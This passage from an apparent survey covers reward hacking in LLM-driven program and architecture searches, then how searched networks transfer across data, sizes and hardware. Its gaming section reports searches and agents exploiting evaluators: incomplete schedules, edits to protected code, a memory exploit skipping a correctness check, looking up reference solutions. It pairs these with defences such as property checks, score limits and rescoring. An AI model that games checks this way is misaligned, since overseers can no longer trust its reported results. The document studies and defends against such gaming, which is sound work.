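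The boundary between gaming and a bad goal is not sharp, because designers leave many requirements unstated. The tiny language model that met a limit of two bits per byte resulted from a bad goal, since someone had set that limit. A schedule that omits most of its transactions is a case of gaming, even if nobody wrote down that it had to include them.

### How selection spreads an exploit

Even a very rare exploit can win a search. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits the evaluator, a search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing an exploit, and a search of 10,000 is almost certain to contain one. The same increase in candidates raises the best score's bias from luck by only about half. There is also no general limit on how much an exploit can add to a score.

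Evolutionary searches then build on the exploit. In the circle-packing searches of Ishibashi and colleagues, each island holds at most five programs, so OpenEvolve's rule for choosing parents makes a top-ranked exploit the parent of about 70% of the island's next candidates. The exploit also regularly spreads to neighbouring islands. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex without a check for cheating, the highest recorded score was above $10^{10}$, compared with a best honest score of 2.636.

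Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, show that early candidates can strongly shape an LLM-driven search. They ran 12 search systems on five tasks and found that candidates became more alike over time and that early scores predicted the final result. Rejecting candidates that were too similar to existing ones did not consistently help. They did not study gaming, but an early candidate that scored well by exploiting the metric would presumably influence later candidates in a similar way.

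### Requirements that evaluators did not check

Such cases predate language models. In a 2018 collection of anecdotes from digital evolution, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues describe a system that used evolution to repair faulty programs. Given a broken sorting routine, it produced a version that returned an empty list. The tests accepted this because an empty list is never out of order, and they did not check that the output contained the same items as the input.

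In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write faster GPU programs, called kernels, for common machine-learning operations. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*), but within days it published a correction (reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). The evaluation code did not ensure that its check for correct results had run, and in a number of cases the system used a memory exploit in that code to avoid the check. The company credited outside readers who had tested the kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) adds that third parties could not verify the claimed speed-ups.

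Cheng and colleagues reported a simpler gap in an evaluator in December 2025. Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The task was to spread copies of the experts across GPUs so that each GPU had about the same amount of work. One candidate balanced the work well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The evaluator had not checked that every expert was available, so they changed it to require at least one copy of each.

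*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) described a similar gap. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt, and this cache can fill much of a GPU's memory. Poudel and colleagues searched for rules that discard most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. In two of four runs, the best rule was supposed to discard 88% of the cache but scored 95.6 on a test of long texts, which they found suspiciously close to the full cache's score of 95.7. Both rules had kept everything, because the evaluator did not check how many tokens a rule returned.

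Poudel and colleagues added a check on output size and corrected the two rules, whose scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The best rule from their main search scores 84.6 under the same conditions.

### An audit of five scorers

The most systematic evidence comes from Oved and colleagues, who audited the programs in their October 2026 comparison of evolutionary search and independent sampling. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The table's last column shows how removing the exploits changed the ratio of the best evolved score to the best sampled score.

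| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winning programs affected | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Planning data broadcasts between clouds | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Planning data broadcasts between clouds | A false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 to 1.05 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | Excluded from the start |
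| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | – |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | – |

Before the audit, the largest advantage for evolution in the study was a ratio of 5.06, which came entirely from an exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score it produced. Anyone who inspected only the top ten programs would have seen what looked like ten independent confirmations of a false result.

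Only 3 of the 120 winning programs for transaction scheduling contained an exploit, so most single runs would have looked fine. But researchers often run a search many times and report the best result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, the chance that at least one of 40 runs does is about 64%.

How often exploits occur also depends on the language model. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, every winning transaction schedule was complete, but three winning broadcast plans gave a false price.

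### Checks on required properties

The most direct defence is to check that every candidate has the properties a valid answer must have. The two mathematical tasks in the audit had such checks, and no exploit won on either. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejects any arrangement with a point outside the triangle. Poudel and colleagues now check at every stage of scoring that the rule returns the right number of tokens, all distinct and within the valid range.

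These checks take almost no computing time, but someone has to think of each property in advance, and obvious requirements are the easiest to forget.

An upper limit on the score can reveal exploits that nobody has anticipated. In circle packing, 26 circles that don't overlap cannot cover more than the unit square's area of 1. This limits the sum of their radii $r_i$:

$$\pi \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2 \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

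Any score above 2.88 must be false. In the cache search, the score with the full cache served as an approximate limit. Where no limit is known, a sudden jump can be a warning. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on a programming benchmark rose by 20% over a weekend. Other benchmarks did not show the same jump, so the company's researchers suspected an exploit and found one.

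A search also needs a rule for candidates that fail a check. Poudel and colleagues class them as invalid instead of giving them a low score. Cheng and colleagues prefer a penalised score, because a failed program may contain useful code. Either rule works if a failed candidate can never outrank a valid one.

### Restricted edits and isolated evaluators

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits, though they give no figures for how often exploits occurred. In one task, a rewritten program removed the limit on GPU memory and continued running. In the broadcast task, where the model was supposed to improve only the choice of routes, a rewrite left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

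Restricting edits also narrows the search. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing from the file any code that the search doesn't need to change.

Software has to enforce the restriction on which code a search may change. OpenEvolve lets users mark the editable part of a program, but Poudel and colleagues found that it accepted edits outside the markers and that its standard prompt did not mention them. In a search of 1,500 iterations, one program had reached a legitimate score of 90.7 by iteration 1,073. By iteration 1,264, another led with 95.6 because it had changed the protected code to keep the whole cache, and the search did not retain the legitimate program. Poudel and colleagues estimate that a fix would take about ten lines of code. Even strict enforcement would not prevent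 exploits within the editable part, where the language model can still write a poor rule.

An isolated evaluator keeps the answers and the scoring code out of the candidate's reach. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a collection of 5,758 machine-learning tasks built this way. Each task stores its answers separately from the files the agent can see. The agent's program runs in a container, a closed-off environment, and writes its predictions to a file that separate code scores. This should prevent the program from reading the answers, and it makes the score harder to tamper with.

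Isolation mostly takes engineering work, because the system needs a scheduler, workers that build a fresh environment for each program, and shared storage for the results. The evidence that it reduces gaming is indirect. The AIRA2 agents did better after researchers moved scoring out of the agents' control, but that experiment changed several other things too. Isolation would not have prevented the gaming in the load balancer example, which exploited only a missing requirement.

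### Independent rescoring and hidden tests

Rescoring means running a promising program again and judging it with different code. It can find exploits after a search has finished, as Sakana's readers did. Oved and colleagues reran a program only when it would have become the best valid one in its run, so each run needed about six reruns instead of 200. If each evaluation were a five-minute training run, the reruns would take half an hour instead of almost 17 hours. They point out that the search could have avoided even these reruns by recording how much of the task each candidate completed.

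Rerunning a program with new code is not enough if that code relies on the same information. The broadcast plans with false prices passed the rerun because the simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program had altered. Oved and colleagues found these plans only by comparing that data with the original network.

Hidden tests are tasks or examples that the search cannot see. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses them to measure gaming across thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up GPU kernels and algorithms. It compares the score the agent can see with its results on the hidden tasks. A gap can mean that a program has memorised the visible tests or relies on their quirks. When Cheng and colleagues tuned a job scheduler on only one pattern of machine availability, it did worse on unseen workloads.

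Hiding tests leaves less data for the search, as holding out any data does. Hidden tests also fail to cover any requirement that the visible tests miss. The load balancer would have balanced the hidden workloads just as well, because it would also have ignored 97% of the experts on those.

### Review by a second model

A second language model can read a candidate's code and judge whether it solves the problem. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this in Vesper, their circle-packing system, by excluding flagged programs from becoming parents. The reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, flagged 7.8% of the programs written by the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6% when the agents could also read a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs it had written itself.

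The review used part of the fixed token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The paper's text says the review improved this model's results, but its table shows the same best score, 2.636, with and without the review. When the agents had the database, the best score was slightly lower with the review. The weaker model's best score also fell, from 2.636 to 2.627 without the database, although there was no gaming for the review to catch.

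In the runs without a review, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 when they reported the results. On this task, that rule did as well as the reviewer. One reason may be that the search reached AlphaEvolve's level after using only about a tenth of its tokens, so it had little to gain from better parents. A reviewer could still be useful for catching exploits with plausible scores, which a score limit would miss. But the experiment had only two runs per condition, and Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer was wrong.

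### Are exploits ordinary bugs?

Some researchers regard exploits as ordinary mistakes in a specification. Poudel and colleagues treat each one as a missing check to add before the search continues. In the Sakana case, Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle error in the company's original code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. This view explains the cases well, since most of the repairs were short and none of the cases requires assuming that a model intended to cheat. The faulty cache rules came from a small change that a human programmer could have made by accident.

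Fixing one exploit often leaves others. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he made the test resemble their normal environment, they evolved to vary their behaviour at random, which let some of them pass. Poolside found the first exploit in its training run easy to fix, but later described others, including looking up reference solutions on the web. Anthropic's research agents have also gamed their evaluators in alignment experiments.

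The second cache exploit is weaker evidence, because it is unclear whether the new size check was active in that run. The broadcast task mostly shows that people do not always fix a known flaw in a scorer. Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that programs had left out data, and the scorer that Oved and colleagues used for the same task ten months later still accepted programs that sent no data.

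Each exploit may be an ordinary bug, but a search makes such bugs much more harmful. In normal software, a rare bug affects the few users who trigger it. A search tries thousands of programs and favours any that trigger a bug in its evaluator. The evaluator therefore needs to be tested not only on typical programs but also on deliberately useless ones, such as a program that returns nothing, returns its input unchanged or completes 1% of the task. If any of these gets a good score, the evaluator needs fixing before the search is run.

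## Whether searched architectures transfer to new data, sizes and hardware

A score that passes checks for luck and gaming still measures an architecture's performance only in the setting of the search, usually one dataset, one model size and one type of device. Most people who use the architecture will work in a different setting, so they need to know whether its advantage transfers.

### Four kinds of transfer and how to test them

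A design can transfer to new data, to larger models, to other hardware or to other tasks. In each case, the test has to include the same baseline in the old and the new setting. If $a$ is the found design, $b$ is the baseline and $M$ is the metric, the share of the advantage that remains is:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{M_{\text{new}}(a) - M_{\text{new}}(b)}{M_{\text{search}}(a) - M_{\text{search}}(b)}$$

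A network that beats ResNet by two points on the search data and by one point on new data has kept half its advantage. A negative fraction means the baseline is better on the new data.

To test transfer to new data, researchers train the searched network and the one it is compared with from scratch on another dataset, using the same recipe and the same amount of tuning. To test transfer to larger models, they enlarge both networks by the same rule and compare them at several sizes. Karpathy's move from 12 to 24 layers tested only one larger size, which can't show whether an advantage is growing or shrinking. Hardware tests take the least compute because the trained networks can run on the new device without retraining.

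Transfer to another task can mean reusing the network that the original search found, which tests the design, or repeating the search on the new task, which tests the search method and its search space.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

NASNet, which Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google published in 2017, was the first well-known case of transfer. They searched for a cell on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels wide, because searching on ImageNet, with its 1.28 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, would have taken too much compute. They then stacked more copies of the cell, widened them and trained the larger network on ImageNet. It classified 82.7% of the images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best hand-designed network, and used 28% fewer operations. AmoebaNet, which came from the evolutionary search with ageing, reached 82.8% at a similar size in 2018, and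 83.9% when Real and colleagues enlarged it to 469 million parameters.

These cells kept an advantage over hand-designed networks on new data and at a larger size. This does not establish that the best cell on CIFAR-10 is also the best on ImageNet. Shukla and colleagues tested that stronger claim on a small scale in their 2026 work on repairing DARTS. They took cells that six methods had found on CIFAR-10 and trained them on ImageNet images reduced to 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10 images.

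| Cell found by | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy (32 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| LP-DARTS | 92.56% | 42.50% |
| P-DARTS | 90.23% | 44.60% |
| PC-DARTS | 89.10% | 42.40% |
| STO-DARTS, version 1 | 89.04% | 42.72% |
| STO-DARTS, version 2 | 87.89% | 42.89% |
| DARTS | 82.57% | 39.09% |

DARTS is the worst of the six cells on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.2 for all six cells but −0.2 without DARTS, so the order of the other five is slightly reversed. The CIFAR-10 results therefore identified a poor cell but did not help to choose among the good ones, much as with proxy scores.

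This is weak evidence because each network trained on a CPU for only about 20 hours on CIFAR-10 and 100 hours on ImageNet, so all the accuracies are far below what full training would give. The cells also differ in size. The LP-DARTS network has 3.46 million parameters on ImageNet and the P-DARTS one has 4.94 million, which may explain part of the gap between them.

### EfficientNet and the MobileNets

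Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le at Google used search only for the smallest version of EfficientNet (2019). The search worked like MnasNet's, but its reward used the number of operations instead of latency because Tan and Le were not targeting a particular device. The resulting network, EfficientNet-B0, reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 5.3 million parameters.

They then enlarged it by a fixed rule. Each step multiplies the number of layers by 1.2, their width by 1.1 and the height and width of the images by 1.15. Operations grow in proportion to depth, to the square of width and to the square of image size, so each step multiplies them by:

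$$1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.92$$

The largest version, B7, has 66 million parameters and reached 84.3% accuracy, about the same as an enlarged AmoebaNet with 557 million parameters. This is a strong example of transfer to a larger size, although the scaling rule accounts for part of the result.

In a separate line of work on phones, researchers measured latency on the device. MobileNetV3, also from 2019, combined an automated search with changes made by hand. Its larger version was 3.2 points more accurate than MobileNetV2 on ImageNet and had 20% lower latency. The MnasNet reward formula did not transfer unchanged to the smaller version. The designers found that accuracy changed more steeply with latency for the smaller model, so they changed the formula's exponent from −0.07 to −0.15.

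Transfer to other chips was also limited. EfficientNet uses depthwise convolutions, which need far fewer operations than ordinary ones. When Google adapted it to the Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks, its engineers found that ordinary convolutions often ran faster. They put both kinds in the search space and searched again. MobileNetV4, from 2024, is a single family of networks meant to run well on many devices, including phone CPUs, GPUs and specialised chips. Its designers again combined search with hand-designed blocks.

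Descendants of these networks are still in use. In 2025, Google's MediaPipe, a toolkit for adding functions such as image recognition to apps, still offered small versions of EfficientNet. Gemma 3n, a 2025 language model for phones, processes images with MobileNet-V5, which reuses blocks from MobileNetV4. Large image models, by contrast, mostly use vision Transformers, which people designed by hand.

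### What better training did for older networks

EfficientNet's lead over older networks came partly from its training recipe. In 2021 Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google retrained ResNet-200, an enlarged version of the hand-designed ResNet. Better training alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small, well-known changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. Their updated ResNets matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs, Google's data-centre chips, despite using more parameters and operations.

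Later that year, Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou retrained the much smaller ResNet-50 with a long, modern training recipe, leaving its architecture unchanged, and it reached 80.4%. Tan and Le had given its accuracy as 76.3% when they compared it with EfficientNet-B4, which reached 82.9% with about the same number of operations. The new recipe therefore closed 4.1 points of the 6.6-point gap.

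The remaining 2.5 points are a reasonable estimate of what the architecture and its scaling rule contribute at that operation count, though a rough one, because EfficientNet-B4 might also improve with a training recipe tuned for it. Wightman and colleagues warn that a recipe tuned for one architecture can be a poor choice for another, and that the better of two architectures may depend on the recipe.

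The objection most weakens EfficientNet's claim to speed on data-centre chips, where the older design was both faster and about as accurate. It weakens the results on phones less, because a better training recipe doesn't change how long a finished network takes to run. The latency figures for MnasNet and MobileNetV3 therefore still hold, although part of their lead in accuracy could come from training.

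### Tasks far from photographs

Researchers developed most of these methods on photographs. NAS-Bench-360, which Renbo Tu, Nicholas Roberts and colleagues released in 2022, contains a more varied set of ten tasks. They include predicting distances within proteins, recognising hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles, and finding traces of cosmic rays in telescope images. The benchmark also includes an expert-designed network for each task.

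*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* lists published results on these tasks, including those of GAEA DARTS, a variant of DARTS that searches anew for each task. These are errors, so lower is better:

| Task | Wide ResNet (general design) | GAEA DARTS | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 23.35% | 24.02% | 19.39% |
| Images on a sphere | 85.77% | 48.23% | 67.41% |
| Muscle signals | 6.78% | 17.67% | 8.73% |
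| Sound tagging | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Fluid flow | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Protein distances | 3.84 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Cosmic rays | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.127 |
| Heart signals | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Satellite data | 15.49% | 12.51% | 19.80% |
| Genome function | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

GAEA DARTS beats the general-purpose network on seven of the ten tasks but the expert design on only three. Repeating the search therefore usually helps someone who would otherwise reuse a standard image network, but a design by an expert in the task usually performs better. On muscle signals, the search did much worse than either alternative.

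The search space is a likely reason. DARTS chooses among operations that suit photographs, such as small convolutions and pooling, but a fluid-flow problem may need an operation that combines information from the whole image at once. AgentNAS uses a language model to write a new search space for each task, and it beat the expert design on all ten. However, some margins are tiny, each result comes from a single run, and the expert designs were already several years old.

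### Searched Transformers

In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le at Google presented the Evolved Transformer, which they found by searching for improvements to the 2017 Transformer. They searched on English-to-German translation, then tested the design on two other language pairs and on predicting text. In translation, it matched the quality of the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. At about seven million parameters, a size suited to phones, it scored 0.7 points higher than the original on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The advantage was smaller for large models.

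In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, in a single codebase. They kept the training settings fixed and compared the models on pretraining loss and several language tasks. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, and the Evolved Transformer was not among the clear successes. The changes that helped were mostly ones that were minor, such as a different activation function (the function applied to each unit's output), had been developed in the same codebase, or made the model larger or slower.

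Fixed settings may have put some designs at a disadvantage, since a new architecture can need a different learning rate. Narang and colleagues argue that a change has limited practical use if it works only after retuning. Their result suggests that many published gains depended on unreported details of the original code.

Primer, which So and colleagues published later in 2021, tested for this problem. They searched over basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers, using small models, and traced most of the best model's gain to two simple changes. One squares the output of the ReLU activation function, and the other adds a short convolution after the projections in each attention layer. They tried these changes in several codebases. At 500 million parameters, Primer reached the quality of a standard Transformer with about a quarter of the training compute. At 1.9 billion, it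 matched a Transformer's results on tasks given with one example, using about a third of the compute. These are different tests, so they don't show that the advantage shrinks with size.

The squared activation function has since spread well beyond Google, although the complete searched Transformers never became standard. NVIDIA used the function in Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, and Karpathy used it in nanochat. It takes one line of code, which made it easy to test elsewhere.

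### ASI-Arch

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a July 2025 paper by Yixiu Liu, Pengfei Liu and colleagues, claims 106 new linear-attention designs that match or exceed the state of the art. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention summarises the earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, so long texts need much less computation. The paper's system, ASI-Arch, used language-model agents to propose, program and test the designs in 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU hours.

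The experiments used models with about 20 million parameters. The team then retested about 400 promising designs at about 340 million parameters, and the 106 designs come from that group. The team trained five of these for longer, and the best scored roughly one percentage point higher on average than Gated DeltaNet, a strong hand-designed model.

Critics objected to the title and to making such broad claims from such small models. Current language models have billions of parameters, so the designs have passed one transfer test but need to pass several more. The count of 106 is also less impressive than it sounds, because if all 400 designs were exactly as good as the baseline, luck alone would put about half of them ahead on any single noisy measure. The designs also descend from one another, so they are not independent discoveries.

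ASI-Arch's search score is also a problem. A third of it came from a language model's rating of each design, and the rest from the loss and benchmark results relative to the baseline, so a design could advance partly because it sounded original. A random search over edits to the same starting network, with the same compute, would show how much the agents contributed. ASI-Arch does show that agents can write and train many working variants of linear attention. It is not yet known whether any of them is useful at the size of a real product.

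### Puzzle: searching inside a finished model

Since 2024 the most practical searches on language models have taken another route, which avoids transfer to a larger size. They start from a large model that somebody has already trained and look for a version of it that runs faster on a given machine. NVIDIA's method, which Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, introduced, works as follows:

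1. For each layer of the original model (the parent), list replacements that need less computation or memory. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and NVIDIA allowed six options for the attention part of each layer and nine for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Some options remove the part altogether.
2. Train the replacements separately to imitate the part they replace.
3. Put one replacement at a time into the parent and measure how much it changes the model's behaviour.
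4. Choose one option for every layer so that the estimated quality is as high as possible within limits on memory and speed.
5. Train the assembled model to reproduce the parent's predictions, which is called knowledge distillation.

The fourth step is an optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every layer } i, \quad \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le B$$

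Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if layer $i$ uses option $j$ and 0 otherwise, $s_{ij}$ is the score of that option, $c_{ij}$ is its measured resource use on the target hardware, and $B$ is the budget. Each layer has $6 \times 9 = 54$ combinations, so there are $54^{80} \approx 10^{138}$ possible models. The method trains the attention and feed-forward parts separately, so it needs at most $(6 + 9) \times 80 = 1{,}200$ trained parts.

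The sum of scores is a proxy that treats the damage from several replacements as additive, although changing one layer alters the input to every later one. A later version of Puzzle reduces the error by compressing the model in three rounds, with some retraining and rescoring after each. In NVIDIA's comparison, this raised the average over ten benchmarks from 68.48 to 69.05, a small gain that may partly reflect random variation.

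According to Bercovich and colleagues, the Llama-based models run 2.17 times faster than their parent and keep 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. They fit on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. Training them took at most 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the parent.

### Faster tokens and faster answers

NVIDIA's *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a speed-up depends on how it is measured. The paper describes compressing gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering. The search removed a quarter of the model's experts. It also limited eight of the 18 full-text attention layers to the latest 8,192 tokens, which reduced the cache of intermediate results by 40%. On eight H100s, the resulting model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, produces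 1.63 times as many tokens per second as its parent when it reads 64,000 tokens and writes another 64,000, and 1.22 times as many with 4,000 tokens each way.

A user waits for an answer, however, and the compressed model writes longer ones. NVIDIA also reports how many requests each model completes in the long-text setting, at three levels of reasoning effort. These figures are for both models with a compressed cache:

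| Reasoning effort | Tokens per request, relative to parent | Requests completed, relative to parent | Parent's accuracy | Compressed model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.09 | 1.48 | 58.19% | 58.67% |
| Medium | 1.57 | 1.03 | 52.89% | 54.93% |
| Low | 1.28 | 1.29 | 44.71% | 48.38% |

At medium effort, the longer answers use up almost the whole speed-up. (The abstract gives 1.29 as the largest gain per request, but the paper's raw results imply 1.48 at high effort.)

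The table also seems to show better quality, but the architecture probably explains little of the improvement. NVIDIA gave the compressed model additional reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning but left the parent as OpenAI released it, so the training-recipe objection applies here too. The compressed model's longer answers also gave it more room to reason.

The same difficulty arises with long texts. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, accuracy at high effort fell from 46.75% to 40.75%, even though NVIDIA had used that test to decide which attention layers to shorten. On RULER, another long-text test, it rose from 45.82% to 56.02%. NVIDIA had also changed how the model encodes the position of distant tokens, and Bercovich and colleagues note that tuning this setting might help the parent too.

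*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) applied the three-round method to NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3-Super. Compression reduced the model from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters, and from 12.8 to 9.3 billion used for each token. When every user receives 100 tokens per second, a machine with eight B200s, the generation after the H100, produces 2.03 times as many tokens in total, according to the paper's tables (2.18 in its text). Average accuracy fell slightly, from 71.93% to 70.74%, with lower scores on nearly every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the score fell by about an eighth, from 17.9% to 15.7%.

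The compressed model's speedup also falls from 2.03 times to 1.52 times when both models use multi-token prediction. With this technique, a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them in one pass.

The gains are largest when memory limits how many requests a GPU can serve at once. The weights of Nemotron-3-Super take up about 70 of a single H100's 80 GB, and each million-token request needs about 4 GB more, so in practice the GPU can serve one request at a time. The compressed weights take up 44.5 GB, which leaves room for eight requests. Total output rises only about fourfold, because each request runs more slowly when it shares the GPU.

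### Searches for small devices and long texts

A search can also start from a memory limit. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes a model for personal computers with a 24 GB memory budget. Its search method is closer to DARTS than to Puzzle. A small network assigns weights to different sizes for each group of experts, and the model runs with a mixture of these sizes while it trains to imitate its parent. A penalty applies when the estimated parameter count is more than 5% from the target. The choice settles after 8 billion tokens, and the model then trains for another 112 billion with a fixed architecture. This long final training addresses a weakness of DARTS, which never scores the network it returns during the search.

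The average score over nine benchmarks fell from 57.58 for the parent model to 54.74. The lower score was measured before further training and before most weights were compressed to about two bits each, so it isn't the accuracy of the released 24 GB model. NVIDIA estimates that the released model takes up 23.83 GB without the components for reading images, which add 1.68 GB.

NVIDIA published Jet-Nemotron in August 2025, having built it by replacing most of the full attention in an existing model. The search kept the feed-forward weights fixed and looked for the layers where full attention matters most. The two-billion-parameter version keeps full attention in only two of its 28 layers and uses mostly linear attention in the rest. NVIDIA reports that it matches or exceeds the accuracy of similar small models such as Qwen3 and generates text up to 53.6 times as fast. That speedup applies to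 very long texts, where the comparison model's cache fills the GPU's memory and leaves room for only a few requests at once. The speedup is much smaller for short texts.

Other searches designed small models from the start. Liquid AI measured speed and memory on the target devices while it searched for the architecture of LFM2, released in July 2025. The resulting model uses short convolutions in most layers and ordinary attention in a few. Liquid AI reports that the LFM2 models run up to twice as fast on CPUs as others of their size. It kept the architecture for LFM2.5 in 2026 and concentrated on more training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes a search that optimised for parameter efficiency. The architecture it found beat every 500-million-parameter baseline by more than 1.21 points on reasoning questions.

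All these speed figures come from the developers. Outsiders can check speed more easily than quality, because NVIDIA and Liquid AI have published model weights, so anyone with the right hardware can time the models. The developers chose both the quality benchmarks and the additional training, so a quality comparison by an outside group would be more informative.

### Does it help to put the hardware in the metric?

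Searches have succeeded most clearly when the goal included speed or memory use on a known device, as with the MobileNets and the Puzzle models. The best controlled evidence is still the MnasNet experiment, in which changing only the reward nearly halved latency but lowered accuracy somewhat.

NVIDIA's two 2026 reports also cover machines other than the main target. In the table, "64K/64K" means 64,000 tokens read and 64,000 written. The last column shows the share of the advantage kept, calculated by applying the formula to the speed-ups.

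| Model | Tokens read/written | Speed-up on the target machine | Speed-up on another machine | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | 64K/64K | 1.63 (H100) | 1.40 (B200) | 63% |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | 4K/4K | 1.22 (H100) | 1.15 (B200) | 68% |
| Nemotron Puzzle 75B | 50K/2K | 1.60 (B200) | 1.91 (H100) | 152% |
| Nemotron Puzzle 75B | 8K/64K | 2.03 (B200) | 1.82 (H100) | 80% |

The first model lost about a third of its gain on the newer machine. The second kept most of its gain in one case and did better on the older machine in the other, although the two machines also used different number formats. So a model can gain speed on a machine that its search did not target. This makes sense for a model that is simply smaller, because any GPU runs faster when it moves fewer weights and a smaller cache. The two machines are closely related, so a phone chip would be a harder test.

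The pattern has causes besides the metric. Speed on a known machine is easy to measure and varies little between runs, so luck inflates the winner's measured speed much less than it would inflate a measured accuracy. The hand-designed baselines also leave more room for improvement in speed, since most large language models repeat the same layer throughout, and some of those layers matter much less than others. Puzzle also starts from the finished model, so it doesn't depend on a small network's result holding for a large one.

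## Whether searched optimisers, learning rules and programs transfer

Automated searches have also produced optimisers, learning rules and ordinary programs. How far these have to transfer depends on how much of the goal the evaluator can check. An optimiser has to work on networks that nobody has designed yet, so a score on a few sample tasks measures only a small part of its job. A GPU kernel has to be correct and fast on one kind of chip, where an engineer can time it. A computer can check once whether a formula for multiplying matrices is correct for all matrices.

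### AutoML-Zero

In 2020 Real and colleagues published AutoML-Zero, which searched for complete learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each candidate had three functions: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to update the memory after each example. An evolutionary search with ageing filled these functions with basic operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. The search ran every candidate on small tasks, such as telling apart two classes of shrunken CIFAR-10 images.

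The search found linear models first, then a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent, and later refinements such as noisy inputs and averaged weights. The best algorithm reached 84.1% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 tasks, compared with 82.2% for a conventional two-layer network. It also beat that network on three other image datasets, by 0.4 to 3 points. Those tasks were as small as the ones in the search, so they test transfer to new data but not to larger models.

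### Lion

In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, applied the same kind of search to optimisers alone. They started from AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. For every weight, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and of its square, and uses both to set the size of each change. Each candidate trained small models for at most 20 minutes on one chip. Because a long search could overfit these small tasks, the team retested the leading candidates on progressively larger ones.

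The winning program contained a lot of clutter. Chen and colleagues deleted two functions that made no difference to quality and one whose result the next step overwrote. The program also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which just gives the number's sign. Two averaging steps, with weights of about 0.9 and 1.1, turned out to be equivalent to a single one:

$$-0.1\,g + 1.1\,(0.1\,g + 0.9\,v) = 0.01\,g + 0.99\,v$$

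What remained is Lion:

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$$
$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,w_{t-1}\big)$$
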